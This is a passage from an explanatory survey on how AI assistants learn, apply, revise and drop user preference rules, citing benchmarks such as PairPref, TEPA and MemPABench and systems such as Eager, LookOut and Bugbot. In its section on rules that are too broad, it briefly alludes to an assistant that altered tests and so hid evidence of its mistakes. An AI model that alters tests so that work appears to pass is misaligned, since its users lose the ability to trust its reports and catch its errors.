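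The four models, of which GPT-5 was the newest, are now dated. Feng and colleagues also claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their figures don't show a clear trend. GPT-5 scored 12%, GPT-4.1 scored 28%, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

Their remedy is to consider how the user worded the request. If i is a possible intention, q the request and m the remembered preferences, then

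P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m).

The first factor on the right is how likely the user would be to choose these words if that were their intention, and the second is how plausible the intention is given the preferences. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so, so that reading of the request is unlikely. A language model ranks the possible intentions by each factor, and the program picks the one with the best combined rank. When there were several preferences, this method raised the share of answers that used all of them correctly from about 1% to 24%. On past failures of a commercial assistant, it raised the share from 48% to 73%, while a simple reminder to judge relevance reduced it to 13%.

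Part of the problem arises in the program that searches the model's memory, before the model reads anything. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions unrelated to a user's stored interests, such as a technical question about web addresses from someone who often discussed cooking. The memory systems still returned entries about the user, and the models often worked them into their answers. GPT-4o mini scored 78 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it used a simple search of past text, and 38 to 48 with three more elaborate memory systems. It scored almost 100 when it had no memory and therefore nothing personal to mention.

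Across all 1,700 test items, memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%, depending on the model and the memory system. Only some of the items test scope. More than half measure whether a model gives similar answers to related questions, and others measure whether it agrees with the user's false claims.

A preference can be on topic and still not apply, so a better search can't solve the problem on its own. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, a user who wants very spicy food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In the first situation they are eating alone, and in the second they are sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the sauce. A program that judged only relevance found the preference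 relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs.

Eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, first chose from four prepared replies. Opus 5 did best, choosing suitable replies for both situations in 66% of pairs. When the models had to write their own answers, none gave suitable answers for both situations in more than 18% of pairs, and they used the preference both times in 71% to 92%. They did so almost as often in pairs where the same model had chosen the right replies. Being shown an alternative may help a model recognise that it can set the preference aside.

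The labels are open to some dispute. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for a self-service urn. Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and walking to another café, and the judge model counted this as a failure, though the user might well have welcomed the advice. Two people reviewed 200 of the pairs, more than half of which Lu and colleagues had revised, and both agreed with the original labels in 180. Nobody checked the judge's scores for written answers against human judgements. Some of the failures may therefore be reasonable answers, but probably not enough to explain a success rate below 20%.

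### When a rule is too narrow

An assistant can also make a rule so narrow that it saves the user no work. If the user declines a sales call and the assistant stores "decline the sales call on 12 March", the user will have to decline the next call too.

Estimates of how often models fail to apply a relevant preference depend on the test. Feng and colleagues found that models seldom ignored one when they wrote answers. But when Lu and colleagues had models choose from prepared replies, the models failed to pick the reply that followed the preference in 21% to 29% of the situations where the preference applied. GPT-4's failures on NLSI, the earlier test of stated instructions, were also often of this kind.

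Attempts to stop assistants from applying preferences where they don't belong tend to make them miss more of the cases where the preferences do apply. Lu and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying to the situation. With this prompt, Opus 5 wrongly chose the preference in 3.6% of cases, down from 11.5%, but it also rightly chose it in 67.6%, down from 76.4%. Seven of the eight models rightly chose the preference less often. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with methods that filter or condense memories before they reach the model. The methods that most reduced needless personal references often made the assistant worse at recalling useful facts.

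Whether the stricter prompt is worth using depends on how often the preference applies and what each mistake costs. Let p be the share of occasions on which it applies, r the cost of having to repeat it and w the cost of a wrong use. For Opus 5, the stricter prompt prevents a wrong use on 7.9% of the occasions where the preference doesn't apply and misses a right one on 8.8% of those where it does. It is worth using if

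(1 − p) × 7.9 × w > p × 8.8 × r.

In the benchmark, the preference applies half the time (p = 1/2), so the narrower rule is better once a wrong use is about 1.1 times as bad as the user having to repeat the preference. If the preference applies nine times out of ten, which may be more realistic for a settled habit, a wrong use has to be about ten times as bad. The user may therefore be better off with the broader rule for the format of a summary. A wrong payment is thousands of times worse than having to answer a question, so a permission to act without asking should stay narrow.

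The two failures also differ in how easily the user notices them. A user who has to repeat an instruction knows at once that the assistant has not learned it, and each repetition gives the assistant reason to apply it more widely. A rule that is too broad can do damage before anyone notices, especially if it hides the evidence, as the altered tests did.

Still, if an assistant always prefers the narrow rule, it will ask more unnecessary questions, and its user becomes more likely to give a sweeping permission. In the permission experiment, the users told the assistant to stop asking because it had asked for confirmation during a trivial chore. One compromise is to widen a rule only across actions with similar consequences. After a few requests to stop asking, the assistant could skip the question for scratch files and old to-do lists but still ask about payments. It would need to record what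 the permission was for, and Liang and colleagues recommend recording this along with the occasion and the person who gave it.

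## Revising and dropping rules

Suppose the assistant has adopted the rule "decline invitations for Thursday from 16:00". One week, the user accepts the sales team's invitation for that time before the assistant has answered it. This is the rule's first wrong prediction, and the assistant has to decide what to change. There are four possible reasons for the error.

| Reason | What may have happened | Right revision | Answer next Thursday |
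|---|---|---|---|
| The rule was wrong from the start | The earlier calls concerned another region, and this one concerns the user's own | Drop the rule and look for a better one | Depends on the agenda |
| The rule has an exception | A grandparent is collecting the child this week | Keep the rule and record the exception | Decline |
| The user has changed | The user now wants to attend and has booked after-school care | Replace the rule | Accept |
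| The circumstances have ended | The school holidays have begun | Suspend the rule until term starts | Accept |

All four leave the same entry in the log. The assistant can tell some of them apart by the user's later answers. A refusal the next week suggests an exception, and a run of acceptances makes an exception unlikely, but the assistant can't tell a change of mind from a school holiday until term resumes. If the rule was never right, some of the refusals the assistant has already sent were mistakes, and the user may want to correct them.

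A program that revises rules using only the log has to favour one of these explanations until more evidence arrives. Some programs look for an exception, while most methods of forgetting treat contrary behaviour as a sign that the user has changed.

### Rules with exceptions

Corapi, Ray and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Rules from User Behaviour*, developed a method for finding exceptions and applied it to a phone that learns which calls its user accepts. They wrote the rules in a logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. In this logic, a program that knows only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, and withdraws the conclusion when it learns that Tweety is a penguin. The method revises rules in four steps:

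1. It collects what the user has done since the last revision. If the user overrides one of the phone's automatic responses, this becomes a new example. The method can also keep older examples from a recent period.
2. It rewrites each rule so that any condition can be switched off and the whole rule can have exceptions.
3. A learning program called XHAIL searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the rules agree with all the examples. It can switch off conditions, add exceptions or write new rules.
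4. The method turns the result back into ordinary rules. It deletes the conditions that XHAIL switched off and turns each exception into a condition beginning with "not". If an exception has no conditions of its own, the method deletes the rule.

Corapi and colleagues ran the method on three days of data from real phone use, with a revision at the end of each day. After two days, the phone had two rules. One accepted calls from college contacts from 07:30 onwards. The other was:

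*Accept a call if it is 07:30 or later and the user is not at Imperial College.*

On the third day, the user was at the college and answered calls from Bob, a home contact, at 13:00 and from Alice, a friend, at 13:05. Neither rule covered these calls. XHAIL could cover them by switching off the condition about the college, but the phone would then also have accepted calls that the user had refused. It therefore added an exception for times when the phone detects the user's desktop computer over Bluetooth. The revised rule was:

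*Accept a call if it is 07:30 or later and the phone is not near the desktop computer.*

This rule is plausible for someone who takes private calls only away from their desk. But it is based on two calls five minutes apart, which are little more than one independent observation. Under this rule, the assistant would also accept a friend's call during a lecture, as long as the computer was in another room.

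Because the method looks for the smallest change, it preserves most of what the phone had learned. Several changes can be equally small, and Corapi and colleagues leave open how to choose between them. In the declined-meetings example, "unless it is a school holiday" and "unless the invitation arrived on a Monday" might both explain the acceptance, and the assistant can consider the holiday only if it has a school calendar. The method also has to fit every example, so even a call the user accepted by mistake forces a revision. Corapi and colleagues leave such errors to future work, along with the tendency of rules to grow more complicated with each revision. They did not measure how well the revised rules predicted later calls.

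### Four ways to forget

An assistant can also let old evidence or old rules lapse without looking for an explanation. Otherwise, as Ding and colleagues point out, an old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks it as expired. There are four common methods:

- A sliding window keeps only the most recent cases, as CAP did.
- Decaying weights keep every case but count older ones for less.
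- An expiry date ends a rule on a set day, whatever the user has done.
- Keyed replacement labels each rule with the matter it concerns. A new rule replaces the old one with the same label and leaves all the others alone.

The table compares them for a user who declines a weekly call for a long time and then accepts it every week. With the window and the weights, the assistant follows the majority of the evidence.

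| Method | What it forgets | Acceptances before the assistant stops declining |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window of ten weeks | Everything older, including evidence for rules that still hold | 6 |
| Weights that fall by 10% a week | Nothing completely, but old cases fade | 7 |
| Expiry date | The rule, whether or not it still holds | None, once the date arrives |
| Keyed replacement by the latest answer | Only the old rule on the same matter | 1 |

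A fast method overreacts to exceptions. If the user accepts one call because a grandparent is helping, an assistant that follows the latest answer will accept the next call too. A slow method handles temporary changes badly. During a six-week summer holiday, the ten-week window would drop the rule just as term began, and the user would have to decline six more calls before the assistant relearned it. An expiry date at the end of term prevents wrong refusals during the holiday, but someone has to know the date and renew the rule afterwards.

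Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a form of keyed replacement that waits for more than one contrary case. For each rule, TEPA counts the cases that support it, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates the probability that the rule still holds as

(s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

TEPA withdraws the rule if this figure falls below 0.3 after at least five cases. On its own, this test would be very slow. A user who had refused five calls would have to accept 14 before TEPA withdrew the rule, and a user who had refused 39, a full school year of calls, would have to accept 93. TEPA therefore also withdraws a rule if its success rate in recent cases falls below 0.34, once there are at least three. If "recent" means the last three calls, two acceptances are enough to end the rule. A user who makes an exception one week in ten, at random, would trigger this withdrawal in about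 3% of three-week periods. TEPA needs three supporting cases before it proposes a new rule, so it may have no rule for a week or so, which is a good time to ask the user.

TEPA moves withdrawn rules to an archive and can bring them back if new evidence supports them. This suits a rule that lapses every holiday, though adding the condition "in term time" to the rule would avoid the errors at the start and end of each holiday. An archive also helps when a user rejects a rule, because the assistant needs a record of that rule to avoid learning it again.

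Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on streams of 160 tasks in which the assistant had to choose a tool. In one phase of 40 tasks, the tool that had worked before stopped working without notice. The table gives the success rate in that phase, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Success after the change |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 21% |
| Replace an entry after a new success | 21% |
| No memory | 31% |
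| Clear the memory after failures | 80% |
| TEPA | 95% |

An assistant with outdated memories did worse than one with none. According to Zhou and colleagues, memory does more harm than good when ξ × η exceeds the benefit of the entries that are still correct, where ξ is the probability that the assistant retrieves an outdated entry and η is the probability that it follows that entry once retrieved.

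The results were less favourable in a test where user preferences changed. After the preferences reversed, a variant of TEPA that tries out each new rule before adopting it succeeded in 87% of cases, compared with 14% for an assistant that kept everything and 84% for one with no memory. Revising rules removed the harm of outdated preferences but did not make memory useful, since TEPA and the assistant with no memory did not differ significantly over the whole test.

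TEPA also depends on correct labels, which the researchers supplied through fixed formats. When they corrupted 20% of the labels in the tool test, success fell from 95% to 78%. Inferred rules are harder to label. If the assistant stores the refusals under "sales" and the acceptance under "Thursday afternoons", it will never detect the conflict.

### When an instruction and a rule conflict

A user can also contradict a rule in words. An explicit instruction should normally outrank an inferred rule, because the user has said what they want and the assistant has only guessed. A reasonable order, from highest to lowest, is:

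1. what the user asks for in the present case
2. standing instructions that the user has stated
3. inferred rules that the user has confirmed
4. inferred rules that nobody has confirmed.

An instruction for the present case should override a standing rule without repealing it. An assistant should treat "Accept this one" as an exception and "I can do Thursdays now" as a new rule. In *TellOnce*, Zhou and colleagues take a similar approach. The prompt to the model states that the user's current instructions take precedence over learned rules, and the program removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. Any change to a rule must be based on the user's own words.

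Giving stated instructions priority over inferred rules protects them from an assistant's mistaken inferences, but it can also keep them in force too long. Suppose a user once said "never book me before 9:00" and has since accepted an 8:30 meeting every week for two months. The behaviour suggests the instruction is out of date, although the user may have had no choice about the meeting. The assistant should keep following the instruction and ask whether it still holds, because answering one question takes little time and a wrong guess either way would be repeated every week.

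A broad instruction can also conflict with a narrow inferred rule. A user who says "accept everything this week, I need to catch up" may not have thought of Thursday's school run, a time the assistant has learned to keep free. Under the ranking, the assistant would accept a request for that time, but it has a specific reason to doubt that the user meant to include it, so it should check first.

A correct ranking helps only if the model follows it. Zhou and colleagues gave six models coding tasks with 29 checks on users' past corrections. The models satisfied 32% of the checks without any rules, 55% with all the rules in the prompt, and 70% when a checker also examined the work against the relevant rules. A checker would enforce an outdated rule as strictly as a current one, so assistants with checkers have a greater need for a reliable way to revise rules.

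### Rules that prevent their own correction

All these methods need evidence that a rule is wrong, but applying the rule can prevent that evidence from being collected. In the example, the assistant learned of the acceptance only because the user happened to open the invitation first. Normally, the assistant declines the call at once, so the user never decides. When the school holidays begin, the user would accept, but the log still records another refusal. If the assistant counts its own refusals as evidence, it becomes more confident in the rule every week; otherwise its confidence stays the same.

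Mistaken rules are especially likely to go uncorrected when they hide something from the user. If the assistant wrongly accepts a meeting, the user can see it in the calendar and remove it, but if the assistant wrongly declines one, the user may see no sign of the mistake.

One method in the TEPA test replaced an entry only after a new success, and it had a similar problem. The assistant kept choosing the old tool, which kept failing, so there was never a new success to trigger a replacement. The method did no better than keeping everything. On a separate test that stated each new fact directly, the same kind of replacement did as well as TEPA, with 89% of answers correct. Corapi and colleagues call balancing the use of learned rules with exploring revisions an open problem.

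There are several remedies, each with a cost:

- The assistant can mark its own actions in the log and leave them out when it counts evidence. This costs almost nothing, but only prevents false confidence.
- It can report what it has declined and offer to reverse it. The user has to read the reports, and a reversal may come too late.
- It can prepare a refusal and let the user send it. Every case then produces evidence, but the user saves much less work.
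- It can watch for outside signs, such as school holiday dates. This requires knowing the reason for the rule and does not detect a change of mind.
- It can occasionally ask the user and not act. This detects any kind of change, at the price of some interruptions.

A simple calculation shows how often to ask. Suppose the assistant asks about every nth weekly call and declines the rest. A question costs the user q, a wrong refusal costs w, and in any week the rule has a small probability h of going out of date. On average, the assistant will send (n − 1)/2 wrong refusals before the next question reveals the change, so the weekly cost is about

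q/n + h × w × (n − 1)/2,

which is lowest when

n = √(2q/(h × w)).

If the rule goes out of date about once in 40 weeks and a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a question, the assistant should ask every four weeks, or every two weeks if a wrong refusal is twenty times as bad. The calculation assumes that the user's answer reveals whether the rule has changed. But an answer about one week's call can reflect an exception, so the assistant should also ask whether the rule still holds.

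### Repeated updates on AppWorld-P

Gan and colleagues tested whether an assistant that revises its memory after every complaint eventually learns what the user wants. They gave a simulated user five fixed preferences about text messages and payments. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 24 training tasks, and after each task that violated a preference, the assistant received a complaint and updated its memory. The researchers compared four update methods, each adapted from a published system to fit the benchmark:

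- ACE keeps a list of up to 12 preferences, and the model proposes additions and changes to single items.
- TEPA, in this version, replaces an entry as soon as a different one arrives under the same label, without counting evidence.
- TRACE, based on *TellOnce*, turns complaints into automatic checks and lets the assistant try a task up to three times.
- Reflexion keeps the model's three latest written reflections on what went wrong.

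After every six tasks, the researchers froze the memory and tested it on new tasks. The assistant violated the preferences in 88% of applicable cases when it had no memory, and in 7% when all five preferences were stated outright. ACE, TEPA and TRACE reduced the rate to between 40% and 50% within six tasks but made no lasting progress after that. ACE and TEPA ended near 48%, and TRACE near 57%. Reflexion did little better than no memory.

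Much of the remaining gap may come from the complaints, which left out essential details for two of the five preferences. For example, they mentioned that a payment note lacked its category tag but never specified that the tag was "[personal]". If all five preferences applied equally often, an assistant that followed the other three perfectly but never guessed these two would still have a violation rate of 40%, not far below the 48% of the best methods.

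Missing details don't explain everything, though. Gan and colleagues also tried a method that rewrites the whole memory after each complaint. It ended near 69% with ordinary complaints and near 78% with detailed corrections, so the extra detail did not help. The user's preferences never changed, so the experiment tested how well assistants learn rules from complaints but not how well they drop old ones.

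Gan and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why progress might stop. It has three main assumptions:

1. The update procedure stays the same over time, and each update makes memories that started out different more alike. On average, it reduces the distance between them to at most a fraction ρ of what it was, with ρ below 1.
2. A memory that lies further from the best one for the evidence has more violations, by at least μ/2 times the square of the distance. With enough evidence, measured violations also match the true rate.
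3. The updates are biased. Even if the assistant started from the best memory, the next update would move it away by a distance that stays at or above some β₀ > 0 in the long run.

Under these assumptions, the assistant's memory settles into a stable pattern, but its expected violation rate stays above that of the best memory by at least

μβ₀²/(2(1 + ρ)²).

With μ = 1, β₀ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the excess is 0.02. Neither more interactions nor a different update procedure with the same bias would remove it.

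The conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption. If updates always push the assistant away from the best memory, it can hardly stay there, and Gan and colleagues did not measure whether ACE or the other methods have such a bias. The first assumption also excludes rules that prevent their own correction, such as declining every Thursday call. An assistant with that rule and one that asks about each call may never develop similar memories.

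### Preferences that change over months

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, directly tested how assistants handle changing preferences, using a benchmark called MemPABench. It covers 14 preferences about how an assistant should deal with the user, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. Each preference has separate settings for work and personal life. Four simulated users, modelled on anonymised television characters, each have 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months. They seldom state their preferences and mostly reveal them through their reactions.

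Each user changes one setting on five occasions, each time after an action by the assistant has an unwelcome consequence. An assistant passes the test for that setting only if it chooses correctly both before and after the change. The table shows the average pass rate for four language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Memory | Correct before and after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| MemOS (searches stored memories) | 10.8% |
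| Mem0 (searches extracted memories) | 14.2% |
| Search of the raw messages | 15.0% |
| One text file, read in full | 25.4% |
| Correct setting supplied | 98.3% |

A model that always follows its own default fails every time, because the correct answer changes. Random choices would pass roughly 20% of the time, judging by the benchmark's 45% chance of guessing a single setting. The text file therefore followed changes only slightly better than random choices would, and the three search-based systems did worse. The scores also include cases where the assistant had never learned the original preference, so they don't separate failures to revise a preference from failures to learn it. They cover only 20 changes, and users had just two more sessions on each changed preference before the final test.

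The search-based systems often stored the right information but failed to retrieve it. In a sample of final tests, they supplied the model with an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the text file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder, and all the systems had stored the objection. The system that searched raw messages retrieved the reminder but not the objection, and the model chose to send unprompted messages again.

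The text file had the opposite weakness. Li and colleagues also tested preferences that differ between work and personal life, and in 27% of these pairs, the assistant with the text file applied one context's preference to the other. One user had asked in a personal session to deal with one task at a time, and the program recorded this under a general heading. When the user later corrected the assistant at work, the program kept the general rule and added an exception for closely related sub-tasks. Three of the four models still handled work tasks one at a time. The program had made the smallest revision that fitted the complaint, but the original rule still lacked the condition it needed, "in personal matters".

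## How users can check and veto inferred rules

In the MemPABench case, an assistant kept handling work tasks one at a time because of a sentence in a text file. If the user had opened the file, they could have added "in personal matters" to the sentence within seconds. A program that revises rules from behaviour may need weeks of evidence to work out what the user already knows. But the user can correct a rule only if they see it in time and understand it.

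### Four points of intervention

A user can step in before the assistant adopts a rule, when it first applies the rule, before each action that matters, or afterwards.

| Point | What the user judges | What a "no" prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | The rule as a whole | Every use of it | The user has to imagine future cases |
| At first use | The rule applied to one real case | This action and later ones | The first case usually resembles those the rule came from |
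| Before each consequential act | One action | That action | Frequent questions |
| Afterwards, through a list and an undo command | Rules and past actions | Later uses, and any harm that the user can reverse | The user has to remember to look |

Programs from around 1990 already covered most of this range, and *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) describes several of them. PERIDOT, a tool for building menus and scroll bars, asked the user to confirm each inference. Metamouse, which learned drawing tasks, needed approval for every action. Lantern, by contrast, customised a program without asking and abandoned a change if the user undid it.

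An assistant can combine these checks. It might ask once about a rule for declining meetings, show the user the first refusal before sending it, and list later ones in a weekly report. Refusals to important clients could still need approval each time.

### Eager's predictions

Cypher's own program, Eager, let users check a rule by watching it predict what they would do next:

1. The user repeats a task, such as copying the subject line of one message after another into a list.
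2. When Eager finds a pattern, its icon appears on the screen. Eager then highlights in green the button, menu item or text that it expects the user to select next.
3. If the user selects something else, Eager revises its program. A matching choice counts as confirmation.
4. When the predictions look right, the user clicks on the icon and Eager finishes the task.

After a user selects buttons 1 and 2, Eager highlights button 3 as its prediction of the next step. Checking the prediction takes almost no extra effort, because the user would have carried out these steps anyway. The user doesn't need to understand an abstract rule.

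In one study, seven people who knew nothing about Eager each performed three tasks. They completed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. Three people clicked on the icon as soon as it appeared, without checking the predictions. Three others did several more steps by hand first, and one never clicked. All seven felt uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over. In response, Cypher made Eager save a copy of anything it was about to change and added a mode in which it paused for approval before each action. He had not yet tested whether these changes helped.

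Predictions of this kind can't show where a rule will stop. Cypher imagines a user who expects a program to delete every document in a folder and then watches it delete every document on the disk. Each prediction would have looked right until the folder was empty. A calendar assistant that marked each new invitation with its planned answer would have the same problem. "Decline Thursday from 16:00" would look right every week of term and go wrong for the first time in the holidays.

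### Two thresholds

Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent suggested an action when its confidence passed a "tell-me" threshold. Above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and added the action to a report that the user could inspect. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse.

The agent calculated its confidence from the five stored cases closest to the new one:

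confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁)/(d₂/n₂)) × m/5.

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted answer, and n₁ is the number of nearby cases with that answer. Similarly, d₂ and n₂ are the same measures for other answers, with n₂ at least 1, and m is how many of the five cases are close enough to count. If the result is negative, the confidence is 0.

This score measures resemblance, which is not the same as the probability of being right. In the declined-meetings example, the sixth sales call would match the five earlier refusals exactly, so d₁ would be 0 and the confidence would be 1, the maximum. Any do-it threshold below 1 would let the agent decline the call unasked after only five cases. For a finance meeting on Thursday at 16:00, with the distances used earlier, the confidence would be

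(1 − (1/5)/(2/1)) × 5/5 = 0.9,

although the user has never received such an invitation. To set a threshold sensibly, a user needs to know how likely the agent is to be right and what a mistake would cost.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), derives the thresholds from these two quantities. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

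Let p be the probability that the user wants an action, b the benefit of a right action, c the cost of a wrong one and a the cost of a question. If doing nothing counts as 0, the expected values of the other two options are

act: p × b − (1 − p) × c

ask: p × b − a.

Asking gives the same benefit as acting, because a user who wants the action says yes. It avoids the error but always costs a. Acting is therefore better than asking when

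p > 1 − a/c,

and asking is better than doing nothing when

p > a/b.

The table gives the best choice when a right action is worth 1 and a question costs 0.5.

| Cost of an error | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, such as a misfiled invoice | Below 50% | 50% to 75% | Above 75% |
| 20, such as a wrongly refused client | Below 50% | 50% to 97.5% | Above 97.5% |

If a question is annoying enough, it may not be worth asking. With a penalty of 2 for an error and 0.7 for a question, the assistant should act when p is above 2/3 and otherwise do nothing.

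Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that a failure to help is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut's users could enter their own values for these outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, and LookOut accordingly waited longer to make its offer when the message was longer.

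Eric Horvitz recommends that an assistant do less when it is unsure. If his scheduling assistant, LookOut, couldn't identify the day of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An assistant that drafts a refusal without sending it follows the same principle.

### How many cases are enough

The calculation needs a value for p. A simple estimate comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability that the next case will follow the pattern as

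(s + 1)/(n + 2)

if s of the n cases so far have followed it. TEPA uses the same formula to judge whether a rule still holds.

After five refusals out of five, the estimate is 6/7, or about 86%. The assistant should act if the penalty for an error is 2, because the threshold is then 75%, but ask if the penalty is 20, because the threshold is then 97.5%. With an unbroken record, the estimate passes 75% after three cases, but it passes 97.5% only after 39, a full school year of weekly calls, when it reaches 40/41.

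Laplace's rule assumes that each case has the same probability of following the pattern, independently of the others, and that every value of this probability was equally likely before any cases were observed. But thirty-nine refusals in term time are no evidence about a call in August, and refusals of the same weekly call aren't independent. Every rival rule that fits the record would also get an estimate of 40/41 in the same week. The estimate is reasonable only for another call of exactly the same kind in the same circumstances.

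Horvitz's calculation also applies to each occasion separately. With a penalty of 20 for an error and 0.5 for a question, an assistant that followed it would ask about every call from the second to the 39th, for a total penalty of 19. Asking once about the rule itself, after the second or third refusal, might carry a penalty of 0.5. That question is harder to answer, though, because the user has to judge cases that haven't happened yet, so the assistant has to give them more information than a yes-or-no question about the next call would.

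### What a proposal should contain

A proposal that a user can properly review has six parts. In the example, the assistant has settled on the day and hour as the explanation but knows nothing about the school run.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | The invitation is for a Thursday, from 16:00 |
| Action | Decline it and send a short apology |
| Supporting cases | Five refusals, all of the sales team's weekly call |
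| Counterexamples | None, but no other invitation for this time has arrived |
| A case it would newly cover | A finance meeting on Thursday at 16:00 |
| Expiry | In three months, unless the user renews it |

The supporting cases let the user see what the assistant may have misread. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws inferences about people from their ChatGPT histories and links each one to the messages behind it. Participants used these messages to tell whether the tool had misunderstood the context or made something up, and to decide what to correct. One participant, for example, had brainstormed ideas for a course about acting, which the tool mistook for a personal interest in acting.

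"None" under counterexamples can mean that the rule has passed many tests or that it has never been tested, so the assistant should specify which in its proposal.

The newly covered case shows the user something beyond the next repetition, which Eager's predictions couldn't do. The assistant should choose a case on which the rival rules disagree. If the user says they would accept the finance meeting, the rule about the slot is wrong. Adding a case several months away, such as the sales call on the first Thursday in August, might well prompt the user to reply "only in term time".

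An expiry date on an inferred rule limits the damage if neither the assistant nor the user notices that the rule is missing a condition. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants also wanted inferences to expire, and objected when one that was useful for a single task stayed available indefinitely.

Six parts are a lot to read for a rule about where to file invoices. When a rule's action is minor and reversible, the assistant may need to show only the condition and the action, with the rest available on request.

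### Rejecting an action, narrowing a rule and vetoing it

When a user says no, the assistant has to work out what they are objecting to:

- If the user rejects one action, the assistant accepts this week's call, records an exception and keeps the rule.
- If the user narrows the rule, the assistant adds a condition, such as "in term time", and continues to apply it elsewhere.
- If the user vetoes the rule for good, the assistant stops applying it and keeps a record of the veto, so that it doesn't learn the rule again from the same evidence.

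Lantern treated any undone change as a reason to drop the customisation, so a user couldn't make a single exception. With Maes and Kozierok's agent, a single correction might not be enough to change what it did. Users could respond to an automatic action with "don't do this action again", and one way the agent learned from this was to store the right action as a new example. Suppose the agent declines the sixth sales call and the user overrules it. The memory now holds five refusals and one acceptance of the same call. At least four of the five closest cases are still refusals, so with this correction alone the agent would predict another refusal the following week.

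A lasting veto is harder to build for rules in plain words, because a language model can reword a vetoed rule and propose it again. After a veto of "decline calls from sales", it might propose "protect the user from sales meetings". The assistant could catch this by comparing the cases that the two rules cover instead of their wording, but the twenty logged invitations are not enough for that comparison. In the log, "from sales" and "Thursday from 16:00" cover exactly the same cases, so a veto of the first would also block the second, which is much closer to what the user wants. The comparison has to include cases that only one of them covers, such as a sales meeting on Tuesday at 11:00.

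How an assistant should treat a veto also depends on the user's reason for it. Monteiro and colleagues recommend letting users correct or withdraw inaccurate inferences, restrict the use of accurate ones they want to keep private, and let temporary ones expire. A similar distinction applies to rules. If the user vetoed "answer work messages at midnight" because they regret the habit, the assistant shouldn't propose the rule again when it sees more evidence of the habit. If they vetoed a rule because its condition was wrong, new evidence may support a corrected version, which the assistant can propose but shouldn't adopt without the user's approval.

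### Bugbot and Alexa

Cursor, which makes programming tools, offers a program called Bugbot that reviews proposed changes to code, known as pull requests. In April 2026, the company announced in Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* that Bugbot could learn rules from a team's feedback. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, names three sources: reactions to Bugbot's comments, replies that explain what was wrong with them, and comments by human reviewers about problems that Bugbot missed. A rule then goes through four stages:

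1. Bugbot turns the feedback into a candidate rule.
2. It evaluates the candidate against new pull requests.
3. If enough evidence accumulates, it makes the rule active, and the rule begins to influence reviews.
4. If an active rule keeps getting negative feedback, Bugbot can disable it.

Users can edit or delete a rule, but Bugbot activates rules without waiting for approval. That is defensible for a program that mainly writes comments, since a developer can ignore a bad comment. In the forum request *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, one customer points out that the learned rules form a second collection, without version history, that can contradict the team's written rules. The customer would like a person to review each proposed rule as they would a code change.

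According to Cursor's documentation, a learned rule in *Bugbot* has a name, an instruction and an optional list of file paths. If the list is empty, the rule applies to all the code in the repository. These fields state the rule's condition and action, but there are none for supporting cases, counterexamples or an expiry date. Bugbot offers two useful checks after a rule is adopted: a command that lists every rule a particular review used, and a statistics page that shows how many of the findings involving each rule the team accepted.

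The acceptance rate may not reveal a mistake in a rule that makes Bugbot ignore a certain kind of problem, because the team may have no findings of that kind to accept or reject. The mistake would come to light only if a human reviewer noticed what Bugbot had missed, which is another case of a rule preventing its own correction.

Zhao reports that over 110,000 repositories had enabled learning and that Bugbot had generated over 44,000 rules, about 0.4 per repository. Before merging a change, developers now resolve 78% of the problems Bugbot reports, up from 52% in July 2025. But Zhao attributes that rise to the company's earlier experiments, so it isn't evidence that the learned rules are right.

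Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, has a feature called Hunches that is close to Maes and Kozierok's two thresholds, but with on/off settings instead of numbers. TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands* reports that from 2018 Alexa could offer to turn off a light that was still on when the user said "Goodnight", but the user had to confirm. Amazon later let users make such actions automatic, based on their earlier requests and behaviour. Hunches is on by default, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Users have to turn on automatic actions themselves, as Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* explains, and can do so separately for lights and for plugs and switches.

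One exception is automatic grouping, which is on by default. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Automatic Grouping?* explains that Alexa groups devices by their names or by how the user typically uses them together, so that one command controls them all. A command to a wrong group could switch off more devices than the user intended, but this is usually easy to reverse.

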